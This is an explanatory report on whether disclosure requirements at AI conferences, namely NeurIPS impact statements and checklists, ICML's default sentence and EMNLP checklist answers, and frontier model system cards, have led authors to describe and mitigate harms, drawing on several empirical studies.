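# What AI capability papers disclose about harm mitigation, and whether disclosure requirements worked

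## What are authors asked to disclose, and what would count as success?

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, publish much of their work at conferences. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, publish long reports of their own. Since 2020, conferences, journals and lawmakers have asked both groups to state what harm their work could do and what they have done about it.

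The question matters most for capability papers, which are papers or reports whose main contribution is an AI system that can do something new or do an existing task better. A harm mitigation is a concrete step that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as restricting who can download a model, filtering its answers or capping the speed of a robot arm. Naming a risk does not mitigate it, and authors who are required to write about harm may name many risks but few steps to reduce them.

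### How a paper is reviewed, and how a model report differs

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest AI conferences, and its disclosure rules are the most studied. Under the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references, appendices and a checklist. The organisers can desk-reject a paper, meaning reject it without review, if it breaks the formal rules, for instance by revealing who wrote it. The remaining papers go to reviewers, some of whom have also submitted papers in the same round. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall.

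An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then sums up the concerns that could decide the outcome. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a trial that moved a first version of this summary ahead of the authors' reply, so that authors would know which concerns to answer. Under the NeurIPS calendar (2026), authors could respond from 22 to 27 July. They could argue and add results, but they could not submit a revised paper. Reviewers and area chairs had until 10 August to finish their discussion, and decisions were due on 24 September.

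Social effects are a small part of peer review. The review form has a question on whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward candour about possible harm. Reviewers can also raise an ethics flag on a submission that may have a serious ethical problem. If a paper presents a method with evident dual use (usefulness for both beneficial and harmful ends) but doesn't discuss it, the reviewer may ask for a revision or recommend rejection, though by then the research is finished.

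AI developers usually publish frontier model reports without outside peer review, so no reviewer can ask for another experiment first. The developer decides which tests to report, judges the results and publishes the report when it releases the model. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* for the model Claude Opus 5 that it had found "no new concerning alignment properties" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

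Scrutiny usually comes after publication, from whoever has the time. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, about a later model, started from a card of more than 200 pages. Developers also correct themselves. Anthropic amended its account of a test called BenchCAD in the card for two earlier models, because it had described a grading change that it had not applied to the runs behind the published scores. One exception to the pattern is a study of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which appeared on the cover of the journal *Nature*. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of that study asked what standards should apply when large models are presented as scientific achievements.

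### Four forms of disclosure

To see how the forms differ, suppose a university team builds a system that can imitate anyone's voice from ten seconds of speech, and submits a paper on it.

An **impact statement** is a free-text section on a paper's possible effects on society. For example, a team that built a voice-cloning model might write that criminals could use it for telephone fraud, so the team will share the trained model only with researchers who sign an access agreement. NeurIPS began requiring impact statements in 2020 and dropped the separate section a year later.

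A **checklist** is a fixed list of questions with short answers. In its submission template, NeurIPS (2026) asks for "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a justification of one or two sentences, and it rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist. The team could answer the question on safeguards with "Yes. Section 6 describes the access agreement." ACL Rolling Review, a review service for research on language processing, also asks for a section number with each "yes". It rejects submissions without review if they systematically omit both section numbers and justifications.

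The wording of the NeurIPS questions limits what readers can learn from the answers. One question is whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. The guidance adds that authors "could also discuss" ways to mitigate the negative effects, so discussing mitigation is optional. Another question covers safeguards, but only for the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can generally answer "no" to either question if they give a reason.

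**Ethics review** is a separate reading of flagged submissions by people the conference recruits to consider ethical questions. An ethics reviewer of the team's paper might ask the authors to state whether the speakers in their training recordings consented. According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers, this second round of review produces advice and suggested mitigations and is not meant to punish. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds but rarely do. If a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to make its ethics review public, which makes the process hard to study from outside.

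A **system card** is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards; a model card is the shorter, older form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the two are one model in two configurations, and that Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This statement describes a mitigation, whereas the one about Claude Opus 5 quoted above describes a finding.

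### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review for this purpose owes much to *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared as a blog post in March 2018. Its twelve authors complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their inventions and leave out the harms. They compared this to a medical profession that reported what treatments cure but never their side effects.

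They proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider all reasonable effects on society, good and bad, with citations. As a first test of "reasonable", they suggested that if the media have reported widely on a harm relevant to a paper, its authors should address that harm. For example, someone seeking money for robots that care for old people at home would have to discuss the home care workers who might lose their jobs, more than a million people in the United States alone.

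Hecht and colleagues proposed that when work does more harm than good, its authors should outline the technology or policy that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If no such outline was plausible, grant reviewers should be very critical, because taxpayers should not fund work that harms them. The group found papers a harder case but favoured publishing them. The research community would instead hold a scientist's choice of projects against them in hiring and promotion, much as it does plagiarism.

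Peer reviewers therefore penalize papers for failing to discuss harm. In one of the group's examples, reviewers reject a paper on predicting illness from social media data because it omits the threat to privacy. They could have accepted the same method if the paper had discussed that threat rigorously. Hecht and colleagues also expected authors to start changing their technologies, but the rule doesn't require it. They predicted that some authors would write boilerplate general enough to fit another paper unchanged. They discouraged this, but thought it better than the existing habit of almost never mentioning harm.

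### What disclosure was supposed to achieve, and why it might not

Conferences adopted the idea quickly. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) report in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* that the major machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics conferences introduced requirements similar to those of NeurIPS. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) gave the fullest early assessment in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They were sympathetic to the experiment but thought its success "by no means guaranteed".

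Proponents hoped that requiring authors to write about consequences might lead them to think about those consequences, and that over some years a generation of researchers might come to choose its topics differently. They also hoped the statements would inform others. The people who build a method know its technical limits, so their warnings could reach policymakers before products do, and disagreement between statements could show where experts need to talk. The most ambitious hope was that researchers would change the work itself by looking for fixes or turning to safer directions.

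These hopes call for different texts, since a private worksheet would serve reflection but readers can use only something public and specific. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) put reflection first and warned against statements that serve as an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research or as a way to escape desk rejection. Prunkl and colleagues complained that the NeurIPS organisers had never explained precisely what the requirement was for, so nobody could tell whether it was achieving its purpose.

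Critics doubted that authors can foresee how others will use their work. A general technique may end up in thousands of applications, and even social scientists who specialise in forecasting such effects find it hard. Hecht and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that authors already predict benefits in papers, and especially in grant proposals, so they can also foresee some harmful uses. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) went further in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, arguing that machine learning researchers win money and influence by claiming social benefits, and that nobody holds them to account when those benefits fail to appear. This is a good reply to authors who promise benefits, but it has less force against a theorist who promises nothing. Authors could also correct the imbalance just as well by deleting their promises as by disclosing harms.

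Another complaint is that computer scientists seldom have training in ethics or social science. Prunkl and colleagues worried that asking them for a paragraph on society would make the subject look trivial. They cited an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscientists applying for British research grants had to list possible harms to health, the environment and society. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they described feeling "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. This evidence comes from another discipline, but it seems a better argument for giving researchers help with the task than for dropping it.

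The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because training does not change those incentives. Writing an impact statement takes time from the experiments that get a paper accepted. Universities and companies like to hear about benefits, and a company's lawyers may not want its staff to publish how a product could injure someone. Authors who respond sensibly to these pressures will mention small risks, or risks that threaten nobody's interests. Deng and colleagues later interviewed 25 industry researchers and found cultures that put innovation and speed first, with too little support for assessing harm. Prunkl and colleagues thought reviewers should assess the statements so that authors would take them seriously. They also recognized that very prescriptive guidance might produce boilerplate, and that reassuring text could make readers feel safer than they should.

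Timing also weakens the case. A conference can ask every author about wider effects, but it asks when the project is over. At that stage authors can still hold back a model or add a safeguard, but they can hardly choose a different project. University ethics boards and funders intervene before the work starts, although the boards mostly look at harm to study participants and funders mostly ask about benefits.

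### Five outcomes

People who call a disclosure requirement a success may mean any of five things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Compliance.** Authors supply the text. Anyone can establish this by counting. The bar can be very low: under the 2020 NeurIPS rule, as Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, report, the shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable".
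2. **Specificity.** The text concerns this particular work and would be out of place in another paper. Establishing this takes a reader who knows the field.
3. **Checking.** Someone other than the authors compares the text with the code, the data or the released model. Review records or outside tests can show it.
4. **Change.** The authors alter the research or its release because they had to disclose. The evidence has to include what they would otherwise have done, from earlier drafts, for example, or from interviews.
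5. **Less harm.** Fewer people suffer injury, fraud or discrimination, or they suffer less of it. Only data from outside the paper can show this, and many other causes act on the same numbers.

Compliance and specificity can be judged from documents, but judging change requires knowing what researchers did. Change can also happen without the other two. For example, a researcher who abandons a project after thinking about misuse has changed course but leaves no statement to count.

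Suppose the voice-cloning team had written a different paper. The night before the deadline, a student adds two sentences saying that the method, like all generative technology, could be misused and that the authors encourage responsible use. The team answers "yes" to the checklist question on social effects and points to those sentences. It also answers "yes" on safeguards and points to a licence that forbids unlawful use. Together, these disclosures meet the conference's requirements.

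The two sentences would fit a paper on generated images equally well. The busy reviewers see that the section exists and raise no flag, and nobody asks how the team would enforce the licence. The team had decided months earlier to release the trained model for anyone to download, and it does so on the day the paper is accepted. That week, fraudsters download the model and start using it to phone pensioners, imitating the pensioners' grandchildren.

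## What did authors write when NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory?

NeurIPS required a separate impact statement in every paper for only one year. In its *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs told authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The organisers' reason, quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, was that as AI spreads, researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products.

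The rule was broader than review by university ethics boards. NeurIPS asked all authors, including those working on algorithms with no human data, about effects that might appear years later in someone else's product. Many authors had probably chosen their projects before they heard of the rule, since the news site VentureBeat covered it on 24 February 2020 and papers were due on 5 June.

### What NeurIPS told authors and reviewers

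The official guidance was short. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) linked to two outside guides and to one paper with an example discussion. Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, who also studied the rule, wrote one of the guides, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, and labelled their suggestions unofficial. The paper template suggested four points to cover, and some authors worked through them one by one.

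NeurIPS also softened the requirement by letting authors write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. Exempting general methods is odd, because a general method can end up in more products than a narrow one. The organisers gave theorists a sentence to copy: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." They gave other authors an outline with gaps to fill in, covering a positive impact, possible negative consequences and a caution about what might happen if the system failed.

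The outline had no space for mitigations, and the call for papers didn't mention them either. An author could follow the suggested wording exactly and describe a serious danger without mentioning any way to reduce it.

Authors also risked little by writing a poor statement. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether authors had adequately addressed broader impact, with the options yes, no and only partially. But the organisers had promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. They did reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, for example if the work's primary purpose was to injure people.

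Authors could write long impact statements without losing any of their eight pages of content, because the statements went on the extra pages with the references. The organisers told VentureBeat that they would publish the statements with the papers (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*), so authors knew that colleagues and journalists could read them.

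### How much authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues downloaded all 1,898 accepted papers from the conference website, automatically extracted the impact statement from each, and added the subject area and the authors' employers. The dataset covers every paper NeurIPS published but leaves out the rejected ones, which were the large majority of more than 9,000 submissions. It contains the final versions, which authors could revise after review, so some statements may be better than the ones reviewers saw.

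The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. A few very long statements raised the average, and the median was 138 words. NeurIPS had linked to an example discussion of 191 words. Many authors may have taken its length as a sign of how much the organisers wanted, but the similarity could be a coincidence.

About one paper in ten effectively opted out. The researchers assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, then read the 361 shorter ones and labelled 185 as opt-outs. Of those, 45 were borderline, as were 29 of the statements they labelled as attempts. Counting every borderline case as an attempt would lower the rate to about 7%, and counting every one as an opt-out would raise it to about 11%, so the figure of one in ten is fairly solid. However, it measures only compliance, since 70 words of boilerplate would count as an attempt.

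The rate depended heavily on the subject, as the results of Ashurst and colleagues for four of the ten subject areas show:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Two papers help explain the gap. Ashurst and colleagues cite Joong-Ho Won's paper on the "proximity operator of the matrix perspective function", a tool for solving certain optimization problems, as one whose whole statement was "Not applicable". *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions*, by Mate, Killian and colleagues, studied how to allocate a limited number of actions when acting on a case is the only way to learn its current state. One intended use was health care, where a worker has too many patients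 to reach at once. Even a reader without any mathematics can ask which patients would get fewer visits, but it is much harder to think of a similar question about Won's operator.

So a theorist who opted out may simply have been honest. More surprisingly, three quarters of theory papers did include some discussion, although NeurIPS had told theorists they didn't have to. They may have taken the question seriously, or they may not have wanted to look careless to reviewers. We can't tell which from a word count.

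The differences among applied papers are harder to excuse. The 35 language processing papers in the applications category had statements averaging 340 words, or 223 without one very long outlier. The 96 computer vision papers averaged 166 words, less than the conference as a whole, although vision research has some of the most obvious routes to misuse, including face recognition and other techniques useful for surveillance.

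Opt-out rates differed only modestly by type of employer. Authors opted out in 11% of purely academic papers, 9% of papers by mixed teams and 7% of purely industrial ones, though the last figure represents only eight papers. These rates don't show whether companies discourage candour, because a company's staff can write a full paragraph and still leave out the harm that would embarrass their employer.

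### Which harms they named

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors wrote about harms as readily as about benefits. They counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and ignored those that followed a negation. Positive words appeared in 90% of statements and negative words in 80%. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. The gap was wider when authors assessed their own methods, with 60% of statements containing a synonym for "strength" and 37% a synonym for "limitation".

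The researchers rightly call these counts "a crude proxy". The counts may miss benefits, such as helping doctors find tumours, and harms, such as helping the police follow protesters, even when an author describes them. The 80% is therefore not the share of papers that described a harm. The tilt towards benefits is, however, consistent with what human readers found.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements by hand in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). They looked at whether authors described good or bad consequences, how specific the descriptions were and how much uncertainty the authors admitted. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, some authors left out negative effects, some stated that there were none and others mentioned them only briefly. Some wrote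 only about effects on their own technical field, not on society.

Nanayakkara and her co-authors found these subjects in the sample:

- bias, in 24% of statements
- robustness and reliability, 21%
- privacy, 19%
- the environment, 10%
- interpretability, meaning whether people can understand why a system gave its answer, 10%
- labour, 6%

These are areas of impact, so each can include both promises to reduce a harm, such as bias, and warnings about it. Even counting both, no area came up in more than a quarter of the statements. Bias, robustness and privacy are also topics on which machine learning researchers already publish technical papers. Lost jobs were the leading example in the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, but only about one statement in seventeen mentioned labor at all. Authors seem to have written mostly about harms their field already studied, so policymakers hoping for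 early warning of unfamiliar dangers would have found little in these statements.

Some of the emphasis on benefits may come from a misunderstanding. Grant agencies such as the US National Science Foundation have long asked applicants about "broader impacts", by which they mean benefits. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some NeurIPS authors answered that question instead. Others interpreted the rule differently. One team considered only whether there would be immediate effects, for instance within six months, and another wrote about reproducibility. These statements support Prunkl and colleagues' complaint that NeurIPS never explained the purpose of the rule.

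### Which remedies they recommended, and to whom

Nanayakkara and her co-authors also collected authors' recommendations for reducing harm. A recommendation is weaker than a mitigation because somebody still has to carry it out, and it matters a lot who that is. For example, the inventors of a face recognition method might write that legislators should restrict its use by the police, but those legislators will probably never read the paper. If the inventors instead write that they are keeping the trained model private, they are responsible for doing so, and anyone can check whether the model is online.

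Leaving mitigation to others can be legitimate. Prunkl and colleagues worried that the rule might suggest that individual researchers are best placed to judge and manage the effects of their work, when reducing harm usually takes many parties. Researchers can look for technical fixes, but only governments can pass laws, and the public can put pressure on companies. An author who thinks a problem needs regulation should be free to say so, but saying so doesn't reduce the danger until a regulator acts.

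The 2020 rule gave authors no reason to report steps they had taken to reduce harm instead of just calling for more work. Reviewers had to judge whether the statement adequately addressed negative implications, so a team that held back its model and one that called for "further research" could both get a "yes".

### A specific statement and an empty one

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in which OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3, had the longest statement of the year, at 4,337 words. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use. To study gender bias, the team gave the model the beginnings of sentences about people in various jobs and recorded whether it was more likely to continue with a word for a man or for a woman. The male word was more likely for "83% of the 388 occupations we tested".

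By contrast, Ashurst and colleagues found a paper on transfer learning, which reuses a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. Its authors mentioned that their method "brings risk" but did not elaborate.

Someone with access to GPT-3 could repeat the test on occupations and get a different number, in which case the statement would be wrong. The figure also helps a reader decide whether to let the model draft job advertisements, for example. No experiment could disprove the claim that a method brings risk, and the claim would be equally true of speech recognition or almost any other technology.

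The GPT-3 statement was specific about a harm, but measuring a bias does not remove it. Its authors wrote more about risk than any others in 2020 while presenting the most capable language model of the time, and the length of their discussion doesn't show how much they reduced the risk. The paper's list of contributions credits people who worked mainly on fairness, threats and ethical effects. Few university teams can assign staff to that, so this statement, the best of the year, is a poor guide to what the rule could get from ordinary authors.

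### What authors thought of the exercise

Before the conference opened in December 2020, Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the company Element AI asked researchers how they had approached their impact statements. Their report, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), draws on an anonymous online survey of 50 people, only 37 of whom (74%) had submitted a paper. Respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on mailing lists, chat groups and social media, so people with strong feelings about the rule were perhaps more likely to take part. No one compared the respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, so the percentages are best read as describing only these 37 or 50 people.

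The great majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, while a NeurIPS paper commonly takes months. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Almost half did not find it challenging.

Respondents disagreed about the requirement. One called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some felt unqualified to judge effects on society, and some theorists thought the exercise was speculative because any application was so far away. One supporter valued the rule because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 44% agreed and 56% did not.

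The organisers had told authors in advance that a weak statement would not get a paper rejected. More than three quarters of the respondents who had submitted papers believed that the statement had played no part in the decision, and almost nine in ten found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Most of those who had spent less than an hour on the statement had their papers accepted. One respondent predicted that statements would become "pro forma", because authors would be able to copy from the previous year's papers.

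When asked what would have helped, 92% of survey respondents wanted examples. That is a reasonable request for an unfamiliar task. Good examples show authors how concrete a statement can be, but authors may also copy the examples' wording as boilerplate the following year.

Abuhamad and Rheault report how authors wrote their statements, whether they thought reviewers cared and how they felt about the rule. They report no case in which an author changed a method, withheld a model or dropped a project because of the rule. The remark about being forced to reflect comes closest to evidence of an effect, but it concerns only researchers' thinking.

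### Why one year cannot show an effect on research

NeurIPS applied the rule to every author at once, so the 2020 conference has no comparison group to show what researchers would have done without it. A cleaner test would have been to pick half the authors at random, ask them to write a statement when they started a project, and later compare how the two halves designed and released their systems.

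Papers from earlier conferences are a weak comparison because statements were not compulsory in 2019, so there is no matching text. One could compare behaviour instead, such as how often authors restricted access to a trained model in each year. But NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review in 2020, and public concern about AI was growing. If authors had become more careful, the compulsory statements, the review or public concern could have been the cause. Papers from another conference that did not require statements in 2020 would help to separate these causes, provided that similar people submitted similar work to both conferences.

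The timing makes a test even harder. Authors had about three months between the announcement and the deadline. If writing a statement in June 2020 changed how someone thought, the effect would show in their next project, which might appear in 2021 or 2022. By then NeurIPS had replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

Ashurst and colleagues concluded that a single year, with so little guidance, was too short to judge what such statements could achieve. They thought good practice would take time to develop, which is plausible. But the missing comparison would still have been missing after a longer trial. With ten more years of statements from every author, readers could have seen whether the writing improved, but they would have needed other evidence to learn whether the research had improved too.

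## What happened when statements gave way to checklists and a default sentence?

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021. In a post introducing the checklist, the organisers said they had concluded from the first year's feedback that authors wanted "more guidance" on responsible research and "more flexibility" in how they discussed it. The checklist covered reproducibility and research ethics as well as effects on society. Authors could now discuss harm anywhere in the paper or omit it, and NeurIPS did not treat omission as a reason for rejection.

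Most authors left out any discussion of societal impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about nine papers in ten had made a real attempt at a statement. The search could have missed authors who used other words, so the researchers read twelve of the 1,566 remaining papers and found no such discussion. Twelve is a small sample. If one in ten of the remaining papers had discussed societal impact, the sample would still have missed all of them more than a quarter of the time. Even then, the true share would be only about 40%, so many authors in 2020 probably wrote statements only because NeurIPS required them.

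### Who should prevent the harm

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements, which were voluntary. NeurIPS had asked that year about negative effects, but 84 of the statements (36%) discussed benefits, and some discussed nothing else. Another 18 stated that theoretical work has no effect on society.

Liu and colleagues counted 26 impact statements (11%) that proposed a way to reduce a harm and five (2.2%) whose authors had carried one out. Two thirds of papers had no statement, so fewer than one in twenty accepted papers had an impact statement that mentioned mitigation. This count would miss any safeguards described elsewhere in a paper.

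Even the five are weak evidence that authors changed their work. One team working on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, named the environmental impact of training and pointed to an algorithm they had developed that needs less computation. Needing less computation is also a selling point, so the team might well have developed it without any concern for the environment. The proposals also varied a lot in quality. One team listed technical settings that would make it harder to extract patients' private data from a system for hospitals. Another wrote that people should make sure nobody could use the method for "any purpose that may have negative social impacts", but did not explain how.

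When authors assigned responsibility for a harm, they often assigned it to somebody else. Many told people applying the method to use caution, usually without explaining how. Others left the problem to future research. A third group argued that the harm was common to their whole field. For example, one team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that clustering methods can have problems with fairness and privacy but did not expect their paper to add new ones. Liu and colleagues do not report how common these arguments were.

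The clustering team was probably right about its own paper. But every other clustering team can make the same argument, and then nobody has to work on the problem. Telling practitioners to be careful is more reasonable, because a hospital knows more about its patients than a mathematician does. That advice would be more useful if the mathematician explained which assumptions the hospital should check. One team in the sample did roughly this for an image-denoising method by naming the kinds of noise the method might not handle.

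In 33 statements (14%), authors also blamed malicious users they could not control, who might make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) or spy on people. The same few abuses kept coming up, although they ranged in severity from fake news to biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues worry that writing such statements could strengthen researchers' belief that they have no influence over what happens next. This is speculation, since the study didn't measure what researchers believed. But authors who release a model do have some influence, because they decide who can download it.

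### The NeurIPS checklist today

NeurIPS has since reworded its question about harm. In 2023 it asked whether authors had discussed negative effects "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, submissions "are expected to include" such a discussion. The 2026 checklist has 16 questions, and the one on broader impacts now covers positive and negative effects, with no condition about scope.

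The guidance still exempts a lot of work. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational, and wants authors to point out a harmful use if there is "a direct path" to it. For instance, someone who improves image generators may reasonably mention deepfakes, but someone who speeds up neural network training in general does not need to, even though the method would also speed up the training of image generators. NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. This advice is useful because an author who thinks only about misuse by criminals would miss that a face recognition system can help the police track protesters when it works and lead them to arrest the wrong person when it fails.

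For releases with a high risk of misuse, NeurIPS gives usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters as examples of safeguards, and asks for a "best faith effort". These safeguards differ greatly in strength, but authors can answer "yes" if they use any of them.

NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but generally not papers that answer "no" or "N/A". In the template, it tells authors that it will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in the handbook it tells reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist. NeurIPS also asks authors on the checklist whether their research conforms to its code of ethics, and explains that answering "N/A" means they have not read the code.

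The page limit also discourages authors from discussing harm. In 2020 they could write as much as they liked about it on the extra pages. Under the 2026 rules, a discussion of harm in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, so a paragraph on misuse takes space from the results that reviewers score. Authors can put the discussion in the supplementary material instead, but reviewers do not have to read that.

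Checklists still have advantages over statements. They take little time and remind authors of questions they might forget. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper, so readers can compare them across thousands of papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a test at the 2024 conference of software that helps authors check their answers.

### ICML's default sentence

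The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) moved towards statements instead. For its 2023 conference, it gave authors guidelines modelled on the NeurIPS checklist, but by 2024 it had introduced a compulsory impact statement. Its 2026 call for papers still requires one, as a separate section on ethical aspects and future consequences for society that does not count towards the page limit.

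However, ICML also supplies a statement that authors may use word for word. Authors who use it state that the goal of their work is to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." They may use it if the ethical effects and expected consequences of their work are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning".

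The argument for the default sentence is that some papers have nothing particular to report. Suppose a mathematician proves that a known training method reaches a good solution in fewer steps than anyone had shown before. A longer statement would have to speculate about everything people might train with the method. ICML accepts in its *Research Ethics* guidelines that authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. A standard sentence saves the mathematician an hour, and readers recognise it at once as an opt-out, whereas they might mistake a padded paragraph for an assessment.

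The condition is badly chosen, though, because it depends on how familiar the effects are rather than how serious they are. The harm from deepfakes is well established, so a team with a better video generator could argue that it has nothing new to highlight, even though its work would make that harm worse. In its ethics guidelines, however, ICML expects authors to identify risks directly associated with their methods and strongly encourages them to propose mitigations. A team that uses the default text identifies no risks, so it has none to propose mitigations for.

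ICML relies on reviewers to catch misuse of the default sentence. It warns authors that the sentence "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". The warning may deter a team with an obviously dangerous system, but most authors can reasonably expect that nobody will flag their paper.

Critics also cannot disprove the ICML default text, unlike the sentence that NeurIPS offered theorists in 2020. Theorists who used the NeurIPS sentence denied any foreseeable consequence, so a critic could refute them by naming one. Authors who use the ICML text acknowledge many consequences and report only how they feel about them. The organisers wrote the ICML text as boilerplate to fit any paper.

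Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the default sentence. Counting would be easy because the text is always the same, but the total would mean little without the subject of each paper. It would be unremarkable if nine in ten theory papers used the default, but the same share among papers on surveillance or voice cloning would suggest that authors were avoiding the question. From 2026, ICML publishes the originally submitted version of each accepted paper alongside the final version and the reviews, so researchers could check whether authors replaced the default after a reviewer objected.

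Some authors do not choose between the default text and a statement of their own. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint on testing whether AI agents can build their own software tools, has an "Impact Statement" section that contains ICML's instructions to authors, with the default text still in quotation marks. This is a single preprint and probably an oversight, but a program that looked only for the heading would record it as complying.

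### How authors answered at EMNLP 2025

The best evidence on checklist answers comes from research on language processing. The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) uses a checklist that, according to ACL Rolling Review, draws largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. Until 2025, the answers were not usually public. That June, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the answers would appear with accepted papers. The organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if colleagues could read their answers.

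Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers. The main track published 1,809 of them, and the other 1,405 appeared in Findings, a companion publication for papers that reviewers consider sound but narrower. Of the checklist's 23 questions, five are general, such as whether the authors ran experiments, and 18 are detailed. For the detailed questions, a "yes" requires a section number, a "no" requires an explanation, and "N/A" requires neither.

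A program extracted the answers from the published files using a language model. Jinnath and Zhao compared 2,911 extracted items with the originals by hand and found three errors, so the counts are reliable, though they are hard to interpret.

#### Risks

Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work, based on the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" But they report only 223 explanations for a "no" in the main track, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% probably answered "N/A".

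An author who answers "no" admits that the discussion is missing, while one who answers "N/A" claims that the question doesn't apply. That claim may be true of a paper on the grammar of a dead language and false of a paper on detecting people's political views from their posts. Jinnath and Zhao treat both answers as failures because they think every language model carries risks. The 53% is better read as the share of papers whose authors didn't report discussing risk, which is an upper limit on the share that should have discussed it and didn't. "N/A" also takes authors the least work, whereas NeurIPS asks them to justify even that answer.

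#### Explanations

Jinnath and Zhao rated 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" in the main track as poor, judging by length. Of 2,074 explanations, 213 were empty and 721 had one to ten words. They counted anything longer as adequate.

Counting words penalises short answers that are true and complete. In an appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give examples of good explanations, including "The artifacts are used with their original license" for the question about licences. Their own method would class this eight-word answer as brief, while an evasive answer of twelve words would pass. They acknowledge that the measure is crude and suggest that people read the answers in future. Only the empty explanations, about 10% of the total, are clear failures. Jinnath and Zhao also recommend a minimum word count for explanations, but this would mostly lead authors to write longer ones.

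Comparing the questions is more informative, because the same measure applies to each. Among authors who answered "no" on risks, 17.1% left the explanation empty, the highest rate for any question; for the question about using AI assistants, the figure was 3.1%. Explaining why a paper leaves out its risks is harder than writing that one used a chatbot only to correct grammar. A "no" to the risks question means only that the paper doesn't discuss them, though Jinnath and Zhao describe authors who left the explanation empty as claiming that their work has no risks.

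#### Cited sections

A "yes" answer should be easier to check because it comes with a section number. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that cited their "Limitations" section as the discussion of risks even though it covered only technical weaknesses. For example, a paper might admit that its system is slow on long documents without discussing whom the system could hurt. They don't report how often this happened. They have linked the answers to the text of the cited sections but have not yet analysed whether the sections answer the questions.

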